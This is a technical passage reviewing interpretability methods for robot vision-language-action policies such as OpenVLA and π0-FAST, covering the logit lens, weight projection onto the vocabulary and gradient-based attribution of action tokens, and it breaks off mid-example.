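Vision-language models have the same gap in their training, since they usually learn to predict text and not image patches. Researchers have studied their image positions in much more detail, and the results depend heavily on the choice of lens. Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LatentLens*, compared three methods on 15 models:

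| Method | What it compares a patch's hidden state with | Patches with an interpretable reading |
|---|---|---|
| EmbeddingLens | Input rows | 32% |
| Logit lens | Output rows | 24% |
| LatentLens | Hidden states of words in real sentences | 68% |

Krojer and colleagues built LatentLens by running about three million image captions through each language model and storing the hidden states from several layers. For a given image patch, the method finds the stored states closest in direction to the patch's hidden state and returns the words they came from. A patch showing part of a tall building might match the word "stories" in a caption about a building with many stories.

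The gap arises because patches in the first layers most resembled words from the middle layers, around layers 8 to 16. By then, a word's hidden state has taken in its context and no longer looks like the word's row in either the embedding or the unembedding matrix. The logit lens can't correct this mismatch. Someone who used only the logit lens would conclude that early image positions hold little that language can describe, but with LatentLens, most patches were interpretable at every layer the study examined.

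The percentages depend on a generous standard. GPT-5 counted a patch as interpretable if any of its top five words fit, even if the word named something elsewhere in the image. Its judgments agreed substantially with those of human annotators on 1,020 examples. The same standard applied to all three methods, so it can't easily explain why LatentLens found almost three times as many interpretable patches as the logit lens.

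LatentLens uses captions as its references, so by itself it returns words even for a hidden state that represents a movement. To identify movements, an analyst would have to add hidden states from recorded robot steps to those references and label each with the command that followed.

The plain logit lens can be more useful at image positions when it compares only a few candidate words. *Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) ranks a correct word such as "red" only against competitors such as "green" and "blue", then combines the ranks across layers with a small trained classifier. Together with a similar check for the object itself, this method detected whether the image evidence was present with a score of 0.95 for LLaVA-1.6-7B and 0.91 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The layer at which the evidence became readable varied with the model and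 the attribute.

Veikherman and colleagues also estimate that in 84% of LLaVA's errors and 70% of Qwen's, the model had encoded the evidence for the correct answer but failed to use it. A clear word at an image position may therefore have little effect on the output, and the same could be true when a robot reaches for the wrong object.

Another approach is to train the model so that the lens works. *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses the lens's readings as a training signal, which ties each patch's hidden state to words for what the patch shows. OpenVLA was not trained this way, and robot training may even have made its image positions harder to read. *From Recovery to Drop-off* (2026) compares two models that differ only in action training, and reports that this training made depth information harder to decode from the late layers.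 A lens that works on a base model's image positions therefore needs to be tested again on the robot model.

### Does the lens transfer to robot policies?

Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, say that the logit lens doesn't carry over to VLAs because their actions "live in a control space rather than the language vocabulary". They studied OpenVLA and π0.5, and built a different method that links internal features to events such as a grasp.

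Jin and colleagues are right about the part of π0.5 that moves the robot, because no output row stands for the continuous values that its action expert produces. The reason they give doesn't hold for OpenVLA. As they note, each of its actions is a string of seven vocabulary tokens, each standing for one of 256 bins. Each bin has an output row, which the model uses to choose the movement. Once the analyst relabels the tokens, the logit lens works at an action position as it does in a text model.

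A narrower version of their objection still holds after the relabelling, because the lens can recover a command from a hidden state but can't identify the behaviour the command belongs to. In a text model, the top token is often a word whose meaning is clear on its own. In OpenVLA, the best possible reading is something like "5 millimetres down, in this slot, at this step". That movement could be part of a grasp, a push or a mistake, and we could tell which only from the steps that follow. Jin and colleagues make this point when they write that a VLA reaches a meaningful outcome only after many correct steps.

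*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Mechanistic Interpretability of Vision-Language-Action Models* lists seven features of text models that interpretability tools rely on, such as a single output matrix and one pass through the network per output. Depending on its design, a VLA lacks between two and six of them. The tools still produce plausible numbers without these features, but the numbers no longer mean the same thing. OpenVLA keeps the single output matrix, which the logit lens needs most, but it doesn't produce a whole command in one pass, so each command requires seven separate readings instead of one.

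Linear methods may also be unsuited to OpenVLA's middle layers, and the logit lens is linear apart from the normalisation. *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* reports that action-relevant features are hard to separate linearly in OpenVLA, though not in π0.5. The last layer must be an exception, because the model's own output step is linear. If the middle layers encode the movement nonlinearly, the lens will show little until near the end, and it would be wrong to conclude that the model computes the movement only in its late layers.

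No published study appears to have applied the logit lens to OpenVLA's hidden states at action positions and reported action mass or movement by layer. The closest vocabulary readout, in *Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models*, is of value vectors, which are fixed weights. *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States* (2025) examined all 33 hidden states, but it used 66 trained probes to look for facts such as whether a bowl is on a plate. The depth at which OpenVLA's predicted movement stabilizes is therefore unknown, although the model's weights are public and the calculation needs only a few lines of code.

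### A lens without a vocabulary

Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, adapted the idea to policies with continuous outputs. Their action lens takes a hidden state from a middle layer and applies the step that normally turns the final hidden state into a movement. The four policies they tested, including π0.5 and Nvidia's GR00T N1.7, refine their actions over several denoising steps, so each reading belongs to one layer and one step. They kept the image fixed, changed the instruction, and measured how far the predicted actions moved:

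D = (1/d) ‖â_new − â_original‖²

Replacing the instruction with a random sentence generally changed the predictions most. Naming another object in the scene changed them less, and naming an object that wasn't there changed them least.

This lens needs no lookup table, and there is no risk of confusing a movement with a word. But it returns a movement from every layer, even one that holds no information about movement, as an OpenVLA reading does when restricted to action tokens. Unlike with OpenVLA, there is no action mass to warn the reader about such layers. Jiang and colleagues caution that the readings aren't calibrated predictions of what the robot will do.

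Comparing two instructions at the same layer partly avoids this problem. If a layer adds the same false shift to every reading, the shift cancels when one reading is subtracted from the other. The same comparison would work for OpenVLA, with μ_ℓ in place of the continuous prediction. Keeping the sign of the difference would make the comparison more informative, because a squared distance doesn't show whether the movement shifted towards the newly named object.

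When Jiang and colleagues asked for a different object in the same simulated scene, the lens showed that the intermediate predictions had changed. But the robots still went for the original object in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials, depending on the policy, and for the requested one in 0.5% to 13%.

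## Projecting the model's weights onto its vocabulary

Weight projection needs only the policy's downloaded weights and no robot data, whereas the logit lens requires running the policy on an image and an instruction. For each feed-forward neuron, the method lists the tokens whose rows in the output matrix best match the neuron's value vector. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues developed it on text models in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (2022). Häon, Stocking and colleagues applied it to OpenVLA and π0-FAST in *Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models*.

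### The score behind each list

A neuron with activity aᵢ adds aᵢvᵢ to the hidden state. Leaving out the final normalisation, the logit of token t becomes

uₜ · (h + aᵢvᵢ) = uₜ · h + aᵢ (uₜ · vᵢ)

The part in the last brackets depends only on the weights. Geva and colleagues call it the static score:

rᵢ(t) = uₜ · vᵢ

Sorting the vocabulary by this score gives the neuron's list. OpenVLA has 32 layers of 11,008 neurons, so the method produces 352,256 lists.

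A neuron's activity, which the list leaves out, sets the size and direction of its effect. Suppose "up" has a static score of 0.5. An activity of 4 raises its logit by 2, which multiplies its probability relative to a token with a score of zero by about 7.4. An activity of −4 divides that relative probability by the same amount. In OpenVLA and π0-FAST, the activity is a product of two terms and can have either sign, so a neuron whose list starts with "up" may sometimes suppress that word. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) gives examples of value vectors in a language model that point to toxic words only when their sign is flipped. An analyst should therefore print both ends of each list.

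The final normalisation's learned scales g can also change the order of the tokens, so a more faithful score is uₜ · (g ⊙ vᵢ). When Geva and colleagues compared GPT-2's lists with and without normalisation, the top 30 tokens overlapped by 64.5% on average. They conclude that the concepts stay the same. But a change of that size could determine whether a single action token appears in a list of words at all.

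Weight projection also shares the logit lens's main assumption, that the layers and the output rows use the same coordinates. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, calls this the primary limitation. A neuron in an early layer may write something that only a later layer can use, in which case its list of top tokens means little.

### Patterns in random lists

Geva and colleagues asked graduate students to look for patterns in the top 30 tokens for each of ten value vectors per layer. A pattern counted if at least four tokens shared it. It could be a shared meaning, such as drinks, or a shared form, such as past-tense verbs. The students spent an average of 8.5 minutes on each vector.

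People also find patterns in random lists, so the study included ten random vectors with the same mean and spread as the real ones. The table shows the share of top tokens that fitted a pattern:

| Model | Value vectors | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 37% | 16% |
| WikiLM, trained on Wikipedia articles | 55.1% | 22.7% |

The random vectors averaged about half a pattern each, while the real vectors averaged more than one. Patterns of meaning separated the two groups better. In GPT-2, these patterns covered 24.9% of the tokens for real vectors and 4% for random ones.

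### Before and after robot training

Häon and colleagues applied the same four-in-30 rule to ten value vectors from each of the 18 layers of π0-FAST and PaliGemma. They often call the robot model π0, but the action tokens in its lists come from the FAST version. Both patterns overall and patterns of meaning were about as common after robot training as before. In PaliGemma, one neuron in layer 14 promoted words for mice and keyboards. In π0-FAST, one in layer 15 promoted words for strength, and one in layer 18, the last, promoted given names such as "javier" and "jorge".

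They chose this pair of models because PaliGemma's vocabulary is about eight times the size of Llama 2's, which makes single tokens easier to interpret. Llama 2 splits more words into pieces, so OpenVLA's lists contain fragments such as "oks", "cker" and "pto". Geva and colleagues also warn that this kind of reading may depend on the tokenizer. The finding about word patterns therefore applies to π0-FAST, and nobody has shown that it holds for OpenVLA.

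The comparison could miss a moderate loss. With 180 vectors per model and rates near 50%, the 95% interval for the difference is about 10 percentage points either way. Some patterns also occur by chance, and robot training can't remove those. Häon and colleagues count a list of action tokens as a pattern without meaning, so the overall rate could stay the same even if action tokens replaced words in the neurons' lists. The rate for meaningful patterns avoids this problem and is the better evidence.

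Counting action tokens needs no human judgement, so Häon and colleagues could also do it for OpenVLA. They measured what share of the top 100 tokens of the value vectors in every layer were action tokens. In both models, the share was at least a few percent in every layer and highest in the last. They infer that the policies refine their choice of movement from the earliest layers on, without a sharp switch from processing the task to control.

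The paper also claims that robot training rewired fewer than 25% of the neurons for predicting actions. But it measures the share of action tokens in the neurons' top-token lists, and it gives no rule for when a neuron counts as rewired. A 24% share could mean that every neuron has 24 action tokens in its top 100, in which case training affected every neuron, or that 24% of the neurons have lists made up entirely of action tokens and the rest have none. Training can also change what activates a neuron without changing its value vector, and the lists wouldn't show that.

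### A few percent against a chance rate of 0.8%

OpenVLA has 256 action tokens in a vocabulary of 32,000, so they would make up 0.8% of list entries if every token were equally likely to appear. The rate would be the same for π0-FAST. A typical list of 100 tokens would contain one action token or none. The reported share of a few percent is several times higher, but tokens are not equally likely to appear.

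One reason is the length of their output rows. The static score is

rᵢ(t) = |uₜ| |vᵢ| cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two vectors. For a value vector in a random direction, the scores of a token scatter around zero, and the scatter grows with the length of the token's row. With equal row lengths, a token needs a score about 2.7 standard deviations above zero to make the top 100 of 32,000. A row 20% longer needs only 2.3 of its own standard deviations, which happens more than three times as often.

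| Length of action rows compared with other rows | Expected share of action tokens in the top 100 |
|---|---|
| 20% shorter | 0.1% |
| Equal | 0.8% |
| 20% longer | 2.9% |
| 50% longer | 8% |

Slightly longer rows would therefore produce a few percent in every layer, even if training had not changed any neurons. If the rows were shorter, the same few percent would be much stronger evidence that training had changed the neurons. Dividing each score by the length of the token's row removes this effect.

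A neuron can also promote all 256 action tokens at once. At every action position, the policy has to score these tokens above ordinary words, and it can do this by adding a direction that all their unembedding rows share. A neuron that writes along this direction raises the total probability of the action tokens without favouring any particular movement. Subtracting the action tokens' average score from each of their scores shows whether the neuron also promotes some bins more than others.

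*Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) finds that the tokens ranked near the top for very many hidden states are frequent tokens. In OpenVLA, action tokens are the only frequent outputs, so they could well become hubs too. Their presence in many neurons' top-token lists would then reflect how often the policy uses them, and would be weak evidence about any one neuron.

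Text pretraining might explain the high share in the last layer. In the upper layers of text models, Geva and colleagues found a small group of value vectors that promote generally unlikely tokens, including rare ones. They suggest that these vectors let a finished prediction pass through without changing its top tokens. OpenVLA's action tokens are rare characters, so Llama 2 may have had neurons in its last layers that promoted them before any robot training.

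To separate these explanations, someone would have to count the same token ids in the base model. That means ids 31744 to 31999 in Prismatic-7B for OpenVLA, and ids 254976 to 257023 in PaliGemma for π0-FAST. The paper reports no such count. Mixing the two models' weights would make the check more informative, because a list depends on both the value vectors and the output rows:

| Value vectors from | Output rows from | What a high share of action ids would show |
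|---|---|---|
| Base model | Base model | These tokens were already common in the lists before robot training |
| Base model | VLA | The rows changed, so the tokens appear even for unchanged neurons |
| VLA | Base model | The neurons moved towards the tokens' old rows |
| VLA | VLA | Any of these, or a joint change; this is the published count |

Only a rise in the third combination would directly support the claim that training rewired neurons. This test could still miss some rewiring if training also changed the rows and the neurons changed to match them.

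### Fine-tuning on DROID

Häon and colleagues compared π0-FAST before and after fine-tuning on the DROID dataset. They counted how often each token appeared in the top tokens of the value vectors, and used a two-proportion z-test to measure how clearly each count had changed. Almost all the most significant increases and decreases were in action tokens. The action tokens appeared fairly evenly in the original model's lists, but after fine-tuning some appeared more often than others. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning mainly makes it easier for the model to produce the action tokens that the new tasks use.

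The z-score favours tokens that were common to begin with. When counts are small compared with the number of lists, it is roughly

z = (n₂ − n₁) / √(n₁ + n₂)

where n₁ and n₂ are the counts before and after. A token that goes from 55 lists to 66 has a z-score of 1. One that goes from 5,500 to 6,600 has a z-score of 10, although both rose by 20%. If action tokens appear in unusually many lists, they will dominate a ranking by z-score even when words change by the same proportion. A ranking by ratio would show whether fine-tuning really affected them more.

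The same experiment covered the 200 most frequent tokens in DROID's written instructions. On average, these appeared 1.2 times as often in the top 100 after fine-tuning, with a mean z-score of 1.0. Häon and colleagues suggest that receiving instructions as input during training helps a model keep those words in its value vectors, even though it is never trained to output them.

A z-score of 1.0 is well within chance for a single token, but an average of 1.0 over 200 independent tokens would be strong evidence. These tokens aren't independent, because a neuron that promotes "up" usually promotes "Up" and "UP" as well. The increase also may not be specific to instruction words, since fine-tuning could have made common words in general more frequent in the lists. A good control would be 200 equally common words that DROID's instructions never use.

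### Sorting neurons automatically

Reading lists by hand is slow, so some researchers use a program to match neurons to concepts. This saves time but can determine the result in advance.

Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, projected the feed-forward weights of the PaliGemma part of π0.5 onto a vocabulary of robot-related words. In layer 17, counting from 0, they associated 40.3% of the 16,384 neurons with motion verbs, 18.2% with the state of the gripper, 17.7% with objects, 13.6% with directions and 7.0% with spatial relations. In layer 0, the shares were 25.8% for motion verbs and 6.1% for the state of the gripper. Grant and colleagues interpret these increases as a shift from perception to action.

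The five categories add up to 96.8%, so nearly every neuron in the last layer received a robot label. In π0-FAST, which has the same base model, Häon and colleagues found a last-layer neuron for given names. A scheme with only robot categories would have to put such a neuron under a category such as motion or objects, or leave it out. The shift between layers is more informative than the totals, but the paper gives no matching count for PaliGemma before robot training, so an ordinary vision-language model might show the same shift.

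This method can't be applied to the action expert of π0.5. The expert's hidden states have 1,024 dimensions and the rows of PaliGemma's output matrix have 2,048, so their dot product is undefined.

Babu, Kotevska and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models*, used projection to find neurons for motion in OpenVLA. For each neuron, they took the top 20 tokens, averaged their embeddings, weighted by probability, and compared the result with words such as "up" and "left". They inspected the candidates by hand, removed those that promoted unrelated or conflicting concepts, and kept ten.

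This filter makes sense for choosing neurons to control, but it would bias any estimate of how often words and movements mix. It could discard a neuron that promotes "up" along with a few action tokens because the combination looks like a mixture of unrelated concepts. Most of the neurons Babu and colleagues selected were in the second half of the layers, which they interpret as a sign of stronger alignment with meaning there. Another explanation is that the shared-coordinates assumption may not hold in earlier layers, so projecting onto the output rows could miss neurons there that also deal with direction.

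### Neurons that promote both words and movements

The most interesting lists contain words and action tokens together. Häon and colleagues print several, including these three:

| Model | Neuron | Words near the top | Action tokens near the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 153784 | "up", "Up" | Action 0.428 |
| π0-FAST | 234025 | "slow", "slowly" | 1403, 1327, 1340, 1450 |
| π0-FAST | 273133 | "fast", "faster", "veloce" | 1446, 390 |

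Because all seven slots share the same action tokens, 0.428 means upward movement only in the third slot, and only on robots where positive values mean up. So the match with "up" doesn't by itself show that OpenVLA has learned to connect the word with an upward movement. *SCALE* (2026) describes a policy with separate action vocabularies for translation, rotation and the gripper, so an action token in one of its lists would at least identify the kind of movement.

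The label 0.428 doesn't identify the token with certainty, because OpenVLA's released code can decode a token to 0.424 or 0.431 in normalised units but to nothing in between. The paper may have used a slightly different formula or rescaled the value. The most likely candidates are ids 31818 and 31817, which stand for almost the same movement but had unrelated meanings as characters.

There are at least three ways to explain such a list.

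**A learned link.** Training can tie a word neuron to a movement if the neuron is active when that movement is correct. For a neuron in the last layer, again leaving out the normalisation, one step of plain gradient descent changes the value vector by

Δvᵢ = η aᵢ Σₜ (yₜ − pₜ) uₜ

with yₜ equal to 1 for the correct token and 0 for the rest. The neuron moves towards the row of the correct action token in proportion to its own activity. An "up" neuron that is active whenever the hand should rise would thus come to promote upward shifts. However, many instructions contain "pick up", and the hand usually has to go down before it can pick anything up. A neuron that responds to the word could end up promoting downward shifts, or whatever else tends to follow that phrase.

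**Leftover similarity.** The token may have been in the list before robot training because of its meaning as a character. For example, several of π0-FAST's "high" neurons promote 高, the Chinese character for "high". If OpenVLA had reused a character related to "up" as an action token, looking it up in a table of movements would turn it into an action, and a translation learned before robot training would look like a new link between language and control.

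Häon and colleagues show the top five tokens for each of ten "up" neurons, or about 50 places. If each place has a 0.8% chance of holding an action token, the chance that at least one does is one in three. This estimate is too high, because forms of "up" fill all but eight of the places. For those eight alone, the chance is 6%.

The two π0-FAST neurons come from a set of 24 that the researchers picked for words such as "slow", "fast", "low" and "high". By the same generous estimate, about two of the 24 top-ten lists should contain an action token by chance. The "slow" neuron is harder to attribute to chance because it promotes four action tokens. But if those tokens have similar rows, they would tend to appear together, so their appearance would be closer to one coincidence than to four independent ones.

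The analyst can first read the same neuron in the base model. If the same id is already near "up" in Prismatic, robot training didn't create the connection. If the connection is new, the analyst can look at the scores of all 256 action tokens, not just the highest-scoring ones. A learned preference for rising should favour a range of positive bins, and "down" neurons should favour negative ones. A lone spike at 0.428 would be weaker evidence, though it wouldn't rule out a link if neighbouring bins have unrelated rows. The neuron should also be more active in the third slot than in the others, but checking this requires recordings of the policy running.

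For π0-FAST, the analyst would have to decode the action tokens too, because the paper doesn't show whether tokens 1403 or 1327 correspond to slow movements.

One neuron in layer 1 of π0-FAST shows how a meaning inherited from PaliGemma can be mistaken for one learned in robot training. Its top ten tokens are all action tokens, and eight of them have numbers between 684 and 719. If the labels follow FAST's own numbering, these eight share their ids with PaliGemma location tokens between 304 and 339, which mark positions about a third of the way across or down an image. Location tokens, unlike FAST tokens, have a meaningful order, so the neuron may have promoted a region of the image in PaliGemma and still promote the same ids in π0-FAST. Projecting the same neuron in PaliGemma would show whether it promoted those location tokens there.

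### Does the policy use the concepts it kept?

If a neuron's value vector in a trained policy projects onto a list of related words, this shows that the vector and the output rows are still aligned as they were in the base model, but not that the neuron affects the robot. For example, π0-FAST has a neuron that projects onto given names such as "javier", which are of little use for putting objects into baskets.

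Weights can keep a concept even after training has changed the behaviour linked to it. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined GPT-2 before and after training that made its text less toxic. The value vectors that promote toxic words barely changed, with cosine similarities above 0.99, and they could still produce toxic text. The trained model avoided it through many tiny changes elsewhere. Comparing only the lists of words that these vectors promote would have missed the effect of the training.

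Action tokens can also remain in a model's value vectors after the model stops using them. Grant and colleagues compared the average hidden states of OpenVLA-OFT, which produces continuous movements, with those of an OpenVLA model fine-tuned on the same tasks. The cosine similarities were above 0.999 in layers 1 to 15 and fell to between 0.917 and 0.938 only in the last layer. Averages can hide differences between individual frames, but the result suggests that most of the network changed little. If so, projecting OpenVLA-OFT's value vectors onto the old output rows would probably still yield action tokens, although the model no longer uses those rows to move the robot.

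The most intact word lists may even belong to neurons that the policy doesn't use. The change Δvᵢ is proportional to the neuron's activity, so a neuron that is never active during robot training keeps its value vector, apart from any weight decay. The output rows of ordinary words also barely change, so the neuron's word list stays nearly the same. However, a neuron whose contribution was already helpful would also tend to change little, so an intact list doesn't prove that the neuron is unused.

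To find out which neurons contribute, an analyst has to run the policy and multiply each static score by the neuron's activity at the position that predicts the movement:

cᵢ(t) = aᵢ rᵢ(t)

If the "up" neuron's activity is near zero in the third slot on every frame, it adds almost nothing to the vertical shift there, whatever its list contains. Even a large contribution may be cancelled by other neurons, because thousands of them write to the same hidden state. After Geva and colleagues set aside function words and punctuation, only 11.8% of the top tokens for a layer's combined output in GPT-2 fitted a pattern, compared with 36.7% for single value vectors. This product also doesn't measure a neuron's indirect effects through later layers. Häon and colleagues forced chosen neurons to be active, which changed how the robot moved. Their experiment shows what a neuron can do when its activity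 is imposed, but not how much the policy normally relies on it.

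## Attributing an action token to words, pixels and earlier tokens

For OpenVLA, attribution divides credit for an output among the 256 image patches, the prompt tokens and, from the second action token onwards, the action tokens already produced. The result is usually a heatmap over the image and the prompt. Each heatmap is computed for a single number, such as a token's logit, and with action bins the choice of that number can change which object the heatmap highlights.

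### Five ways to assign credit

Let y be the number to explain and xᵢ the vector for input part i. This vector is the input row for a token or the projector's output for an image patch.

The gradient gᵢ = ∂y/∂xᵢ measures how fast y changes when xᵢ changes slightly. Its length shows how sensitive y is to the part, but not whether the part raises or lowers y. Multiplying it by the input gives a score with a sign:

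Sᵢ = gᵢ · xᵢ

This estimates how much y would fall if xᵢ shrank to zero, on the assumption that y changes in a straight line.

Integrated gradients drop that assumption. The method starts from a baseline input x̃, such as a blurred copy of the image, moves to the real input in N small steps, and averages the gradients along the way:

Sᵢ = (xᵢ − x̃ᵢ) · (1/N) Σₙ ∂y/∂xᵢ, evaluated at x̃ + (n/N)(x − x̃)

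With enough steps, the scores add up to the difference in y between the real input and the baseline, so they depend on the baseline as well as the input.

Attention weights are the proportions in which one position draws on earlier positions in a given layer. They are easy to record, but they don't show what information moved or whether it affected the output. They also don't depend on y, so the attention map for a given frame is the same whether the analyst wants to explain bin 96 or bin 160.

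Grad-CAM, a method from image classification, works on the hidden states of one layer. The classical version averages the gradient of y over all patches to get a weight for each hidden dimension, then computes the weighted sum of each patch's hidden values. It sets negative sums to zero, which for a movement removes all evidence for the opposite direction. Running it on both y and −y recovers that evidence. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (2026), an audit of the method, found papers that use the name for other formulas, some without specifying how they combine layers, attention heads or tokens, so two maps called Grad-CAM may not be comparable.

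Masking means removing part of the input, running the model again and recording the change in y. This measures a real effect instead of estimating one, but every mask needs a new run, and an image with a masked region may be unlike anything in the training data.

The first four methods, as described here, assign credit to patches, not pixels. Each OpenVLA patch covers 14 by 14 pixels, but the vision encoder mixes information between patches before the language model receives them. A patch that shows only the table can therefore hold information about the carrot beside it. To attribute a movement to pixels, the analyst has to extend the gradient back through the vision encoder or mask the input image.

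### The number to explain

In text models, which words get credit depends on which score is being explained. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) uses the example of GPT-2 continuing "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Methods that explain the score of "barking" alone usually give most credit to the word just before it. That word helps explain why a verb ending in "-ing" comes next, but not why the verb is "barking". When the method instead explained the difference between the scores of "barking" and "crying", the credit went to "dog". For "barking" instead of "walking", it went to "stop".

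They then tested 12 grammatical patterns in which a known word determines the right answer. Overall, explanations of a difference matched the known word better than explanations of a single score, which didn't always beat random numbers. This advantage tended to grow as the known word got farther from the prediction. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) also uses such differences and splits each one into contributions from individual input tokens.

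An action token has at least four possible targets:

| Number explained | What a positive score means | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Logit of bin b | The part raises this token's score | It may raise every action token's score equally |
| Log-probability of bin b | The part favours b over the other likely tokens | The nearest bin counts as just as wrong as the farthest |
| Logit of b minus logit of c | The part favours b over c | The answer depends on c |
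| Expected movement | The part shifts the movement in the positive direction | An average can hide two separate options |

The choice of c in the third row determines what the attribution explains. On a robot with a range of ±20 millimetres, comparing bin 160 with bin 161 explains a difference of 0.16 millimetres, while comparing bin 160 with bin 96 explains why the hand moves 5 millimetres right instead of 5 millimetres left.

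### The gradient of the expected movement

The expected movement avoids choosing a second bin. As in the logit-lens readings, it averages the bin centres x̂_b, weighted by each bin's share q_b of the action mass:

μ = Σ_b q_b x̂_b

Raising the logit of bin c increases the probability of c and takes probability from every other bin:

∂q_b/∂z_c = q_b (1 − q_c) if b = c, and −q_b q_c otherwise

Multiplying each of these changes by the bin's centre and adding them up gives

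∂μ/∂z_c = q_c x̂_c − q_c Σ_b q_b x̂_b = q_c (x̂_c − μ)

By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to any input is then

∇μ = Σ_b q_b (x̂_b − μ) ∇z_b

Bins above the expected movement get positive weights and bins below it get negative ones. The weights add up to zero, because Σ_b q_b x̂_b − μ Σ_b q_b = μ − μ. A part of the input that raises all the action logits by the same amount therefore gets zero attribution.

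If only two bins b and c have any probability, the formula reduces to

∇μ = q_b q_c (x̂_b − x̂_c) ∇(z_b − z_c)

so explaining the difference between two logits is a special case, up to a scale. In practice, nobody needs to code these weights by hand. A program can compute μ from the logits and leave the gradient to automatic differentiation.

The expected movement is a poor target when the model is nearly certain or when its distribution has two peaks. If the model gives 99.9% of the probability to a shift of 5 millimetres right and 0.1% to 5 millimetres left, the factor in front of the logit difference is 0.999 × 0.001 × 10, or about 0.01 millimetres. The gradient is therefore tiny, even if the carrot is the only reason the hand goes right. Integrated gradients or masking can still reveal the carrot's influence, because they compare the real input with one in which the model is less certain.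 When the distribution has two peaks, the robot executes one peak and μ lies between them, so the difference between the peaks' logits is a better target. This difference is also a better target for the gripper, whose values usually sit at the two ends of the range.

### A three-bin example

Suppose a policy has only three bins, for 10 millimetres left, no movement and 10 millimetres right. The carrot lies to the right, and a mug partly blocks the way. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose each logit is the sum of four contributions:

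| Input part | Left | Still | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Out:" at the end of the prompt | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Patches showing the robot arm | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Patches showing the carrot | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Patches showing the mug | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Logit | 9.1 | 9.3 | 9.5 |

The softmax gives probabilities of 0.269, 0.329 and 0.402, so the expected movement is 1.32 millimetres right. The weights q_b (x̂_b − μ) are −3.05, −0.44 and 3.49. Multiplying each part's contributions by these weights gives the last column below:

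| Input part | Credit for the logit of "right" | Credit for "right" minus "left" | Credit for the expected movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Out:" | 6.0 | 0 | 0 mm |
| Robot arm | 2.5 | 0 | 0 mm |
| Carrot | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.96 mm |
| Mug | 0.3 | −0.2 | −0.65 mm |

A heatmap for the logit of "right" would highlight the arm and the end of the prompt, which together get 89% of the credit. They explain why the model outputs an action here, but they raise the logit of "left" just as much. The heatmap would also show the mug as supporting "right", even though the mug raises the logit of "left" more and so pushes the hand left.

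### Related words in the instruction

The expected movement removes credit that all bins share, but not credit that comes from one token's old meaning. Suppose the token for bin 160 was once a character meaning "high", and its output row still carries some of that meaning. If the instruction mentions the "top shelf", the word "top" might raise the token's score because the hand has to rise, or because "top" and "high" are related words. The heatmap would look the same in both cases.

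In OpenVLA, comparing neighbouring bins can help separate these explanations, as it does for logit-lens readings. If "top" gets similar credit for bins 159, 160 and 161, the movement is the better explanation, but leftover meaning is more likely if only bin 160 shows the effect. The expected movement averages over many bins, which dilutes the effect of one character.

This dilution doesn't occur when the tokens' old meanings follow the same order as the bins. The PaLI-X version of RT-2 uses integers as action tokens, so a word such as "hundreds" could raise the scores of many high bins at once, which would increase the expected movement.

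An analyst who has the base model can also split the credit. If u is a token's old output row and d its change during robot training, then

∂z/∂xᵢ = (∂h/∂xᵢ)ᵀ u + (∂h/∂xᵢ)ᵀ d

where h is the final hidden state after normalisation. The two terms show how much credit passes through the old row and how much through the change. A large first term is only a hint of word meaning, since the other layers may have learned to use the old row as an arbitrary label.

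### Credit to earlier action tokens

The first action token is the easiest to explain because no other action tokens come before it. By the third, the model's inputs include two of its own outputs, and an attribution method can credit them with influence that came from the image. If the carrot in the image determines the first token, a sideways shift, and the model uses that token to choose the vertical shift, a heatmap for the vertical shift may highlight the first token but not the carrot.

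Gradients can't trace the image's effect through earlier tokens. The model picks the highest-scoring token at each step and feeds it back in as input, and gradients don't pass through that choice. A gradient map therefore shows only the image's direct effect, with the earlier tokens held fixed.

Masking can measure both effects. The analyst hides the carrot and has the model predict the vertical shift twice, once with the original earlier action tokens and once after it generates new ones. If the shift changes by 1 millimetre in the first case and 6 in the second, 5 millimetres of the carrot's effect depend on the earlier tokens.

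Li, Wang and colleagues (*Token Activation Map to Visually Explain Multimodal LLMs*, 2025) found a related problem in image captions. When a model wrote "plate" and later "fork", the map for "fork" also highlighted areas that belonged to "plate". Their method, TAM, compares every patch's final features with the output row of the token being explained. It then subtracts a weighted average of the maps for earlier tokens, giving more weight to tokens related to the current one.

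TAM is poorly suited to OpenVLA's action tokens. Because the image patches come before the prompt, the map for bin 160 would be the same before the subtraction whether the prompt was "pick up the carrot" or "pick up the spoon", and whether the bin stood for a shift or a rotation. The subtraction could make the maps differ, but only by removing different context from the same starting map.

*What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (Makowski, Gode and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar weakness when TAM is applied to models that steer a robot through buildings. TAM located stairs and doors well, but gave diffuse, noisy maps for "move forward", which doesn't correspond to any one object.

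### A number in the instruction and a number in the output

RT-2's test instructions include "move apple to 3", and the PaLI-X version outputs its actions as integers. If attribution links a high score for the token "3" to the "3" in the instruction, the policy may be using the number to work out where the apple should go, or it may be repeating a token from its prompt, as language models often do. Repeating it in a shift slot would send the hand towards one end of its range. Brohan and colleagues restrict the output to valid action tokens, but that can't prevent this repetition, because "3" is one of them.

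A test can set the two against each other. Place the apple between a card that reads 50 and a card that reads 200, and suppose that higher bins move the hand to the right. Give the instructions "move apple to 50" and "move apple to 200", record the expected bin m in the sideways slot, and compute

D = m("200") − m("50")

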